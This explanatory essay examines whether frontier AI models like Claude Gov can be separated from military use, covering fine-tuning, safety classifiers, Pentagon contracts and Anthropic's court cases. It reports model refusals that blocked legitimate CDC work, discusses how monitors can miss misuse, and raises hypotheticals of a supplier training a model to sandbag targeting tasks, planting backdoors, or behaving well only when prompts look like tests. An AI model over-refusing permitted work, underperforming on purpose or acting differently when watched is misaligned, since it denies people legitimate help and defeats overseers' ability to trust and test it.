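# Can a general-purpose frontier AI model be separated from its military uses?

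## What is shared and what could be separated

A general-purpose AI model is a computer system that can translate a letter, write software or summarise reports, depending on what its user types. A few companies build the most capable ones, known as frontier models, and sell them to the public and to US intelligence and defence agencies. In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Claude Gov, a set of models only for national security agencies.

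A student might ask Claude to explain a Persian newspaper article, and an intelligence analyst might ask Claude Gov to check the same article against a secret report. Claude Gov is less likely than Claude to refuse to work with a secret report. But the ability of both versions to read Persian, follow a news story and compare two texts almost certainly comes from the same base model, the large model that a developer produces in its main, expensive training run and uses to make all the versions it sells.

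Can a company keep the analyst's version of a model, and the work and workers behind it, separate from the student's version? Employees who object to military work need the answer to know what they are contributing to. Anyone who wants to hold a company to its safety promises needs it too, because outsiders can try the public model but not the secret one.

### From base model to classified network

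A base model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, software runs a very large collection of text through the program in batches, adjusting the weights slightly after each batch so that the program predicts text better. The final weights are saved as a file. Anyone with that file and enough suitable chips can run the model without the developer's help, so control over a military model depends heavily on who holds a copy.

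The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples, chosen to change the model's behaviour or add a skill. Developers use it partly to teach the model to refuse certain requests. The Intercept reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) that the consumer version of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, declines to rank targets for drone strikes. Refusals that suit the public can interfere with an agency's work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude and found that it refused some prompts. Anthropic and its partners had to adjust the arrangement to fit the agency's needs.

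Anthropic says that its Claude Gov models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and are better at reading intelligence documents, cybersecurity data and languages important to national security. It did not say in the announcement how much training they share with the public Claude. Fine-tuning from a shared base model is by far the most likely method, since training a second base model would cost far more. Anthropic named the same method for its July 2025 Pentagon agreement, under which it was to build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data".

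The developer then tests the result. Anthropic says that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models, though this is the company's own account. The same tests may also have different passing standards, since a refusal that counts as a success in the student's version may count as a fault in the analyst's.

After testing, the developer hands over a copy. Claude reached classified networks largely through two other companies: Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for the military, and Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power. The best public account of the next steps is *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Anthropic's part in deployment ends when it supplies the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. The cloud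 providers and the Pentagon then run their own security tests and evaluations on each new model. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither carries out nor supervises these tests and evaluations, though it responds to feedback. Testing can be slow even for unclassified work. A military version of ChatGPT went through "months of security testing" before the Pentagon approved it for such use, according to Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

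A classified deployment runs on a network cleared for secret information, which may be air-gapped, with no connection to the public internet or the developer's own systems. Anthropic is similarly cut off from Claude's deployment. It cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic told an appeals court that it can influence the model only before operational use begins. The weights stay as they were on delivery, and Anthropic cannot patch them as a software company patches a program. It has to train a new model and go through the whole sequence again, so each replacement brings the results of another round of mostly civilian research onto the classified network.

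Two protections are separate from the model's weights. The safety stack is the set of classifiers, monitors and filters that run around a model, such as a small program that scores each prompt for signs of harmful use. The usage policy is a set of contract terms that prohibit certain uses by the customer. A comparison of the court's findings with OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) shows that Anthropic and OpenAI set up these protections in nearly opposite ways for classified work.

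| | Public Claude | Claude Gov | OpenAI's classified deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Alignment training, with refusals meant for the public | Fewer refusals over classified material | No "guardrails off" models, according to OpenAI |
| Safety stack | Detects harmful use as it happens and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see; cannot intervene | OpenAI runs it and updates the classifiers |
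| Usage policy | Anthropic's full policy | Fewer limits, but no mass surveillance of Americans and no lethal autonomous warfare | All lawful purposes, plus clauses that OpenAI says protect its red lines |

The entries for Claude are based on evidence that the government did not dispute in court, while those for OpenAI are based on a description of its deal that the company published to defend the deal.

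### Four things that might come apart

Separating the model completely would take two base training runs, one civilian and one military, with no weights in common. A strict version would also stop training data, methods and model outputs from passing between the two, because a model trained on another's outputs picks up some of its abilities. The Pentagon has little reason to want this. When it signed its first contracts with four frontier developers, its chief AI officer, Doug Matty, said that using commercially available products would speed up military adoption, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). A purely military base model would also have to keep pace with companies that spread their training costs over the whole civilian market. The companies appear instead to fine-tune separate versions of a shared base model. This can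 keep military data away from civilian users, provided that nobody copies the data or the fine-tuned weights back to the civilian side, but the base model still serves both uses.

*Deployment* is the easiest to separate. Complete separation would need a separate copy of the weights on separate machines, with no prompts, logs or risk scores returning to the developer. Claude Gov came close. But separation that stops a developer from interfering also stops it from noticing misuse. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, warned in a March 2026 memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation. The California district court found nothing in the record to suggest that it could, but the worry makes sense for any supplier that keeps a live connection. OpenAI, which stresses the need to notice misuse, accuses rivals of relying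 mainly on usage policies. It says that running its own safety stack in the cloud lets it check for itself that nobody crosses its red lines, the uses it has said it will not allow.

The *safety work* is harder to divide because it happens both before release, in the research behind a model's refusals and in testing, and afterwards, in monitoring for misuse. Separating it fully would require a second safety team with its own tests and monitors, clearance to read real classified prompts, and the authority to hold a model back. Claude Gov has had about half of that separation. Anthropic did the early safety work for both versions, and the later work passed to the government and its contractors. A decent argument against going further is that if researchers find a way to make the public model more reliable, the military model should have it too. OpenAI takes this view and is deliberately keeping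 the safety work shared, with plans to keep cleared safety researchers involved.

Finally, *the people* can be separated only in part. Cleared staff are employees whom the government has approved to see classified information. Approval takes time; the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance. But clearances only restrict what employees may know, not which models their work improves. An engineer who makes base training more efficient improves government and civilian models alike, and needs no clearance to do it. Complete separation would require one workforce that does only military work and another whose results never reach a government model. The second condition can't be met while the base model is shared, however the company is organised, so an employee can decline every military project and still help build the military's model.

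### Two different aims

People who call for separation may want either of two things, and a company can achieve one without the other. Some want the company kept out of military operations, so that its staff cannot watch, steer or stop what soldiers do with the model. Others want military influence kept out of civilian development, so that the Pentagon's data and priorities do not shape the model everyone else uses.

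Once Claude was running, Anthropic could neither control it nor see how it was used, so in that sense the company took no part in operations, though it had still supplied the tool, which is what many objectors mind. But the July 2025 contracts gave the military a way to influence the companies' models. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract records, which the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Under those agreements, all four companies could receive briefings on military missions and threats, partly "to inform development / release of technologies". The Pentagon also hoped for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in areas such as intelligence analysis and autonomous systems. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies machine learning in war, told the outlet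 that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department. That may well be true of the military tools. It is less clear for the public models, because the contracts allow for influence but The Intercept reported no case in which a military briefing changed a civilian model, and many of the pages are heavily redacted.

A company could also take part in military operations while keeping its civilian development separate. OpenAI's agreement puts its engineers alongside military users, and a February 2026 contract amendment lets them work at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or a field of war. OpenAI could still forbid those engineers to pass anything they learn to the teams that train ChatGPT, which would protect civilian development reasonably well, but its published account of the deal contains no such rule.

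The Pentagon cares a great deal about the first aim, at least where control is concerned. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. The department reasons that the elected government answers for military decisions and that a supplier able to second-guess them puts troops at risk. Some critics of military AI share part of this view. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that it was worrying for private corporations to settle questions about warfare that are a state's responsibility, including what guardrails should constrain its military. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes the military decisions and said that it based its limits on knowing where its models fail. None of this gives the Pentagon a reason to pursue the second aim,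 because a model whose developers know nothing about military needs is a worse purchase.

### The sequence of events to December 2026

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In February 2026 Claude was still the only model on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*. By then the Pentagon was insisting on "all lawful uses", a contract standard that lets the military use a model for anything the law allows. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced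 a supply-chain risk designation, a legal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose product an adversary might sabotage or manipulate. OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks the same day. Anthropic received the formal letter of designation on March 4.

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon reached classified-network agreements with seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX (which by then owned xAI) and the start-up Reflection (Martin, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, 2026). By September 10, about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, and Michael expected the rest to follow by the end of that month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic by designating it a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic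 challenged each designation in a different court. A California judge ruled one designation unlawful on August 27. Earlier in the year, a federal appeals court in Washington had refused to suspend the other while it considered the case, and Michael said in September that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk for that reason (Vincent, 2026). As of December 2026, the Pentagon has several suppliers of frontier models for classified work and no longer intends to use Anthropic, whose deployment has left the fullest public record.

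## What the contracts say about separate models and shared staff

If a company and the Pentagon agreed to keep civilian and military development apart, they would naturally write that into the contract. Outsiders could check very little about such terms until September 2026, when The Intercept published findings from records it had won by lawsuit. The records cover the July 2025 agreements and later amendments. The readable parts describe many exchanges between the companies and the military, and The Intercept reported no clause that keeps anything exchanged away from the civilian models.

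### The July 2025 agreements

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced the four awards as a way to use the "technology and talent" of the frontier companies. Each company was to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". According to The Intercept, the tools now running on classified networks are based on those prototypes, so the terms matter beyond a trial period.

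All four agreements provide for two-way "information sharing." The companies give the Pentagon access to their best language models, comments on its plans for adopting AI, and briefings on how their models perform and how they expect the technology to develop. They also forecast the risks of their own products, and their engineers and policy experts join tabletop exercises that simulate a crisis. Most of this is what any supplier does for a large customer, and it doesn't change the civilian model.

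The information the Pentagon may give the companies in return matters more for separation. Besides the briefings on missions and threats, the department may share benchmark datasets for military uses and its plans for future AI adoption.

A benchmark is a set of test tasks with a way of scoring the answers. A developer that has a military benchmark, such as one on finding contradictions between intelligence reports, can score every new version of a model on it. If two ways of training the base model do equally well on everything else, the developer may well keep the one that does better on the military test. Military needs would then have helped shape the model that students and office workers use, even without military documents in the training data or instructions from an officer. An outsider using the public model would be very unlikely to notice. The Intercept found no evidence that this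 happened, but it is probably the easiest way for military needs to influence the model, because developers routinely use benchmark scores to choose between training methods.

An engineer who has learned in a briefing how analysts work can't repeat classified details to uncleared colleagues, but can suggest that the next model should handle longer documents or another language, and those colleagues can act on the suggestion without a clearance. The Pentagon plainly expected something like this, since informing development was a stated purpose of the briefings.

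The phrase "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" is harder to interpret. In practice it would mean that analysts or soldiers try a model, report where it fails and receive an improved one. The improvements could go into a fine-tuned prototype that only the military uses, which would keep the military and general-purpose models fairly separate. They could also go into the next base model, which everyone would get. The first reading is more natural because the Pentagon was paying for prototypes, but none of the wording The Intercept quoted limits the improvements to those prototypes.

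Cambridge researcher Sophia Goodfriend told The Intercept that Anthropic and OpenAI were still proclaiming firm red lines on autonomous weapons long after they had signed contracts to build "autonomous systems" for the military. The companies' statements and contracts do seem mismatched, but an autonomous system can also be a supply drone or a program that schedules repairs, so the phrase alone doesn't show that any company agreed to build a weapon that its own rules forbid. Later amendments might help clarify this because the Pentagon used them to add items to what it was buying, but the government redacted the descriptions of those items, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

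### The "any lawful use" memorandum

In a memorandum of January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered Pentagon officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by early July (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

Hegseth argued mainly for speed, describing military AI as a race and writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. Emil Michael, the under secretary, made a legal argument. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) quotes him as saying that the Pentagon always complies with the law on domestic surveillance and has "strict comprehensive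 policies" on human oversight of its weapons. If that is right, a supplier's extra limits either repeat rules that already bind soldiers or forbid something that elected lawmakers have chosen to allow. The second possibility is a serious objection to letting companies set any limits.

An "any lawful use" clause would permit much of what Anthropic wanted to rule out, because the law forbids little in the two areas under dispute. In a July letter to Hegseth, US senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war, and that it regularly acquires huge commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data.

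Another, less noticed order in the memorandum bears more directly on separation. Hegseth told the CDAO to get the latest models to the military within 30 days of their public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion". No company could train a separate military base model in that time. A company would have about a month to fine-tune, test and install a government version of its new public model. The military's ChatGPT had needed months of security testing for unclassified work alone. The simplest way to meet the deadline is to supply a model very close to the public one.

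GenAI.mil is the platform through which the Pentagon offers commercial AI to its three million personnel. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI accepted the "all lawful use" clause but supplied the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its standard guardrails, so the model could still refuse some prompts. Google and xAI had accepted the clause earlier and had also removed some of the restrictions built into their models. The clause stops a company from forbidding a lawful use by contract, but companies have disagreed in practice about whether the model itself must then do whatever the user asks.

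### OpenAI's February 2026 agreement, layer by layer

OpenAI took the same approach to classified networks. It accepted "all lawful purposes" in the February 27 agreement and relied on several further layers of protection, which it described publicly the next day.

Cloud-only deployment means that the model runs in data centres that users reach over a network, and never on "edge devices", such as a computer aboard a drone. In a data centre, OpenAI can place its filters between the model and every user. On a machine in the field, someone could remove the filters, and OpenAI would have no way to find out. The limit seems to be a term of the contract, since SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the agreement allows deployment only in "cloud networks", but OpenAI could later agree to wider deployment.

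OpenAI said that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, which includes classifiers that check prompts. If a user asked the model to build a profile of an American's movements from phone records, one of these classifiers should flag the prompt. OpenAI did not explain whether the request would then be blocked, or who would see the alert on a classified network.

In June 2026 President Trump made it harder for OpenAI to keep that discretion. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which the military depends, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A classifier that blocks a prompt prevents use in a small way, and a large enough update to the classifiers might count as a material modification.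 Perhaps the Pentagon could approve each update in advance, but then OpenAI would no longer have full discretion. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against this policy.

*Cleared staff.* According to the February amendment that The Intercept obtained, OpenAI's engineers can work at combatant commands and in other "warfighting support settings". The company also says that its cleared safety researchers are "in the loop", but it did not say whether that means reading a sample of prompts, holding a veto or something in between. Staff on site can learn things that no classifier can, such as whether an officer reads the model's output before acting on it. But the engineers are there to make the system useful to a commander, which can conflict with their role in assuring the company that the commander does not misuse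 it. This layer also reduces separation, because it protects the red lines by sending the company's own people into military work.

OpenAI states its red lines without conditions, and its spokesman Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects them. The contract language OpenAI has published is narrower than those red lines.

| OpenAI's red line | Published contract language | What the limit depends on |
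|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | February: no "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. March: no intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | Surveillance law, and what counts as intentional |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | The system will not "independently direct" such weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Whether any rule requires human control |
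| No high-stakes automated decisions | The system will not take over high-stakes decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules | Whether any rule requires approval |

On weapons and high-stakes decisions, the contract forbids only what another rule already forbids. The published clause requires human control of a particular weapon only if a law or policy already does.

OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later government can't loosen the limits by changing those laws and policies. But the published language gives a version date for only one rule, the January 25, 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The contract cites this directive for a duty to test such systems before deployment. Elsewhere the text refers to "applicable" law and "Department policy", and a Pentagon lawyer could argue that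 these terms mean whatever applies on the day of use.

That argument may come up soon, because Trump's June memorandum also ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Even the 2023 version is vague. According to a Department of War summary, it calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Warren asked Hegseth how the department decides what is appropriate.

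### The March amendment

OpenAI and the Pentagon changed the surveillance clause within days. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the original deal "opportunistic and sloppy". He approached Michael to rework it, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). The February text protected only "private information", which left the Pentagon free to buy Americans' location records from a data broker and have the model analyse them. The new text rules out deliberate tracking of Americans, including with commercially acquired personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

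This was an improvement, and it closed the gap that Warren later described, at least for one supplier. But the ban covers only surveillance that is intentional. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept (2026) in March that this word was a "get out of jail free card". If an agency collects data on foreigners and the model picks out Americans in the process, the agency could say that it never set out to watch them. Warren asked Hegseth whether the contracts allow such incidental surveillance.

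### Cloud-only deployment and autonomous weapons

OpenAI says that cloud-only deployment gives it control over its filters and also means that its model cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because those would need a model on an edge device. The reasoning is sound for one kind of weapon, a drone that has to find and attack targets alone. An enemy can jam the drone's radio link, so it must carry its software with it rather than rely on a model in a distant data centre.

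But a weapon can be autonomous wherever its computer sits. Directive 3000.09 bases its definitions mainly on the human operator's part in selecting and engaging targets, according to the *Defense Primer*, a briefing from the US Congressional Research Service. Suppose a model in a data centre receives video from twenty drones, picks out a vehicle and sends its coordinates to a missile battery, which fires without anyone reviewing the choice. No human has selected the target, even though the model isn't running on an edge device. The system fails if the link goes down, but while the link holds it is in practice an autonomous weapon.

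The think tank CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Hegseth's January memorandum set up a Pentagon project called Agent Network to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). The memorandum doesn't say that agents will fire without human approval, and the term "decision support" suggests that people keep the decision. Still, such an agent could run entirely in the cloud.

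Cloud-only deployment keeps a frontier model from running aboard a weapon, but OpenAI is wrong that it rules out autonomous weapons altogether, because a targeting system could still run from a data centre. The remaining protections against such a system are the conditional clause in the contract, the classifiers and the on-site staff.

### "Safety theater" or a better design

OpenAI argues that its design is still much stronger than a usage policy alone. If a customer breaks the policy on a network the developer cannot see, the developer never finds out, so its right to end the contract is of little use. OpenAI's classifiers and cleared staff could discover a breach, and the company says it could then terminate the agreement. OpenAI's charge that rivals relied mainly on policy is not quite fair to Claude Gov, which had some technical safeguards, but the argument against relying on policy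 alone is strong.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater". The best argument for his view is that whether a request crosses a red line often depends on facts that aren't in the prompt. A request to rank vehicles by the threat they pose looks the same whether an officer will check the list or a missile battery will act on it. A table of phone locations doesn't show whether an agency bought it or obtained a warrant. This missing information also limits the model's own refusals.

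Calling the whole design "theater" goes too far, because classifiers can catch blatant requests, and mass surveillance would take many prompts, which gives a monitor a pattern to find. The more serious problem is that a classifier needs a rule to enforce. If OpenAI blocked a lawful use that its contract did not clearly forbid, the Pentagon could reasonably complain that it had paid for all lawful purposes. Anthropic had asked for an explicit ban without much ability to check compliance, while OpenAI got a more conditional ban with better means of checking. A company that took its red lines seriously would want an explicit ban and good means of checking compliance.

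### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

It is unclear whether OpenAI also agreed to weaken the model itself. In a document labeled P00003, which expands the July 2025 agreement, the Pentagon seeks a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which OpenAI and the government both signed on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of the expanded version, P00003. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft.

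The Intercept asked whether the clause was in the final agreement. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon in the records lawsuit confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Days later, the lawyer said that the document "was not the final version" and that a correct one would follow, but gave no date.

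OpenAI denies that it ever agreed to the phrase. Evans said that the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected the language, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesman, said that the phrase was not in "any active" contract. His denial is slightly narrower than OpenAI's, because it would still be true if a later contract had replaced one that contained the phrase.

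OpenAI's account is plausible because a draft and a final text can carry the same label, and the February 6 signature shows that the parties agreed to something called P00003. But the government released the document as a final contract and its lawyer at first vouched for it, so only the correct version can settle the matter. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, which it disclosed alongside its reporting on the contracts.

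Both accounts agree that the Pentagon asked for such a model. The request may have been benign, since Anthropic openly advertised a similar change in Claude Gov. The problem is the word "minimal", because it makes no exception for requests the model should still refuse. A model trained to that standard would also have differed more from the public ChatGPT than the one OpenAI says it supplied, so in this case more separation between the civilian and military models would have meant fewer safeguards.

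### The other classified deals

Outsiders know much less about the other suppliers in the May 2026 agreements. Warren counts eight companies, adding Oracle to the seven in the first reports. Their technology is to run on Pentagon networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which handle classified information. By July the Pentagon had told Congress and the public almost nothing about the terms except that they allow "lawful operational use".

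*Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals*, in the Altoona Mirror, reports that OpenAI confirmed its part in the deals was the agreement it had already announced, and that one unnamed company said its contract requires human oversight in certain situations. The start-up Reflection had not yet released any model to the public when Warren wrote, so it had no civilian version to separate from a military one.

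Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight contracts by July 20, and asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of these companies narrower terms than it had offered Anthropic. If another supplier obtained firm limits, the Pentagon's objection to Anthropic can't have been simply that vendors may not set limits.

The Intercept found a fully redacted section called "System Oversight" in OpenAI's February amendment, and no such section in the papers for Google or xAI. This doesn't show that those two companies accepted no oversight, because The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network contracts, which may include the section. OpenAI's redacted pages might contain strong oversight powers or only require one meeting a year. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, told The Intercept that OpenAI could do nothing to clarify its deal "except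 release the contract".

Even a complete set of contracts would not show how people use the permissions in them. A contract may let engineers work at a combatant command without any having gone there, and a company may have the right to receive military benchmarks without ever having used one to choose between training methods. Training records and system logs could show whether these things have happened, but the companies and the Pentagon hold those records. The public has learned more about actual practice from Anthropic's lawsuits, in which both sides had to give a judge evidence.

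## What the court cases established about Claude on classified networks

Anthropic sued the Pentagon in two courts on March 9, 2026, and both sides then had to describe in sworn statements how Claude runs on military systems. Each side had lawyers looking for errors in the other's account, whereas nobody has to answer a company's press release.

The most useful evidence is in an August 27 ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California. She ruled by summary judgment, which lets a judge decide without a trial when the two sides don't seriously dispute the important facts. Her description of Claude Gov comes largely from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, and Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. Their account damaged the Pentagon's case, so the Pentagon had a strong reason to dispute it, but it offered no evidence against it. The account is therefore fairly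 reliable on anything the Pentagon could check, such as whether Anthropic can log in to a classified network, but less reliable on what only Anthropic knows, such as exactly what went into the training.

The lawsuits followed three months of negotiation. From December 4, 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Emil Michael of the Pentagon traded emails and draft contract language about the company's two remaining limits, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused, and two designations followed. Lin heard Anthropic's challenge to one, and a federal appeals court in Washington heard its challenge to the other.

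### Claude Gov, layer by layer

Claude Gov has weaker monitoring and a looser usage policy than the public Claude, but the training of the two is harder to compare.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks outright, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons. It also trains the model to follow a "constitution", a document setting out the values Anthropic wants it to have. Judge Gregory Katsas, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), quotes Kaplan as listing "individual privacy and political freedom" among those values. Lin's order doesn't specify how much of this training Claude Gov shares. Claude Gov may well share most of it, because a developer can fine-tune a model to refuse fewer requests involving classified documents without giving it new values. If so, deleting the surveillance clause from the contract might not have been enough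 for the Pentagon, since a model trained to respect privacy could still refuse a surveillance task.

The monitoring differs more clearly, because Claude Gov's monitor only records risk scores. Suppose an analyst asked Claude Gov to pick out protest organisers from thousands of Americans' messages. The monitor might score those prompts very high, but it could not block them, and Anthropic could not read the scores. Only someone in the government or at one of its contractors could act on them, and Lin's order doesn't mention anyone whose job is to check the scores.

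By January 2026 the usage policy for the Pentagon's platforms allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited the two uses in dispute, but Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it. The Pentagon could have ignored the two limits without Anthropic finding out, at least for a while. But that would have broken its contract, and officials who plan to rely on a tool in war understandably want written permission to use it.

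Claude Gov was also offered to civilian parts of government. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, announced an agreement to deliver it to all three branches of government. A congressional office or a court could therefore have used the same line of models as an intelligence agency. Anthropic had separated government customers from the public, rather than military work from civilian work.

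### The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control

The Pentagon's lawyers repeatedly cited the 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Lin's order doesn't describe the prompts. A plausible explanation is that refusals meant to stop amateurs from growing dangerous pathogens can also stop scientists trying to contain them, because the two groups ask similar questions.

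The agency was using commercial Claude, so the incident is weak evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic built partly to avoid such refusals. Lin found no sign that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or careless, or that it was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem.

But the incident does support a more general point in the Pentagon's favour. Anthropic had chosen those refusals with the public in mind, before the CDC entered any prompts, and they still interfered with legitimate government work without anyone at Anthropic having to monitor the agency or disapprove of its work.

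### Control after delivery

The Pentagon based its designation on a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on March 2. Besides warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, he claimed that the model could "drift", getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He also wrote that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

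The claims about shutdown and drift are wrong about how a delivered model works. To switch off Claude Gov, Anthropic would need access to machines that the Pentagon or its contractors control, and Ramasamy swore that it has none. Drift can affect systems that keep learning from new data, such as a spam filter that retrains itself every night. Claude Gov doesn't retrain, so its weights stay the same from one prompt to the next.

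Claude's answers can still become less useful. If analysts ask about a war that began after its training ended, it will have no information about that war except what they put in their prompts. Only a newly trained model can fix this. The cloud providers and the Pentagon test the new model, and then the Pentagon decides whether and when to install it.

Michael soon stopped making the shutdown claim. On March 17 he swore it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk in new models. When the case reached summary judgment, government lawyers told Lin that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They cited "model poisoning" instead, the risk that Anthropic would deliver a new version with harmful behaviour trained into it.

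Lin treated this change as a concession that the shutdown risk was "entirely unfounded". The Pentagon had also audited the Anthropic technology already on its systems for malicious or unintended intrusions, and its lawyers didn't claim it had found any. Lin also discounted the memorandum because of who wrote it and when. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while he was negotiating the contract, after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation.

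One claim about control during operations concerned Anthropic's authority, not its software. In his memorandum, Michael accused Anthropic of wanting "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. An officer would have reason to object, because a commander whose base is under attack by a swarm of drones can't wait for an executive to answer the phone before letting a defensive system choose its own targets. But Anthropic couldn't see the prompts, so it would have had to rely on the military to keep its promise to call. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any say over operations beyond the usage policy itself.

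### Influence before delivery

The Pentagon still had a serious argument after it gave up the shutdown claim. A supplier decides how a model will behave before anyone in government sees it. If people at Anthropic came to believe that a certain kind of targeting was wrong, they could train the next Claude Gov to do it slightly badly. The model might leave one vehicle off a list or rate a weak source as reliable. An analyst who noticed would probably take the mistake for an ordinary error, because language models make many of them.

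Inspecting the model wouldn't settle the matter. Nobody, including Anthropic, can read its billions of weights as an engineer reads a circuit diagram. Testers have to prompt it and read its answers, and they can't try everything analysts will ask. A model could even behave well whenever a prompt looks like a test, as some models researchers built for experiments have done.

The argument also holds if Anthropic acts in good faith. Anthropic openly trains Claude to have values, and Amodei has written that this training gives the model an "identity, character, values, and personality". Soldiers who rely on the model need to know in advance whether those values will lead it to refuse at a bad moment. Anthropic may not know, because it can't predict how general principles will apply to a secret task it has never seen.

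A delivered model never changes, but that doesn't help much either, because military users will want newer models as the old one falls behind. Each new model is another opportunity for the supplier's views to enter the system. In May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned the appeals court of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

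Two of the three appeal judges seemed to accept much of this at the hearing. Katsas suggested setting the kill switch aside, since the Pentagon would still worry that "the model is unpredictable". Judge Neomi Rao said, "This is a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Thayer (2026) later criticized Lin's ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon.

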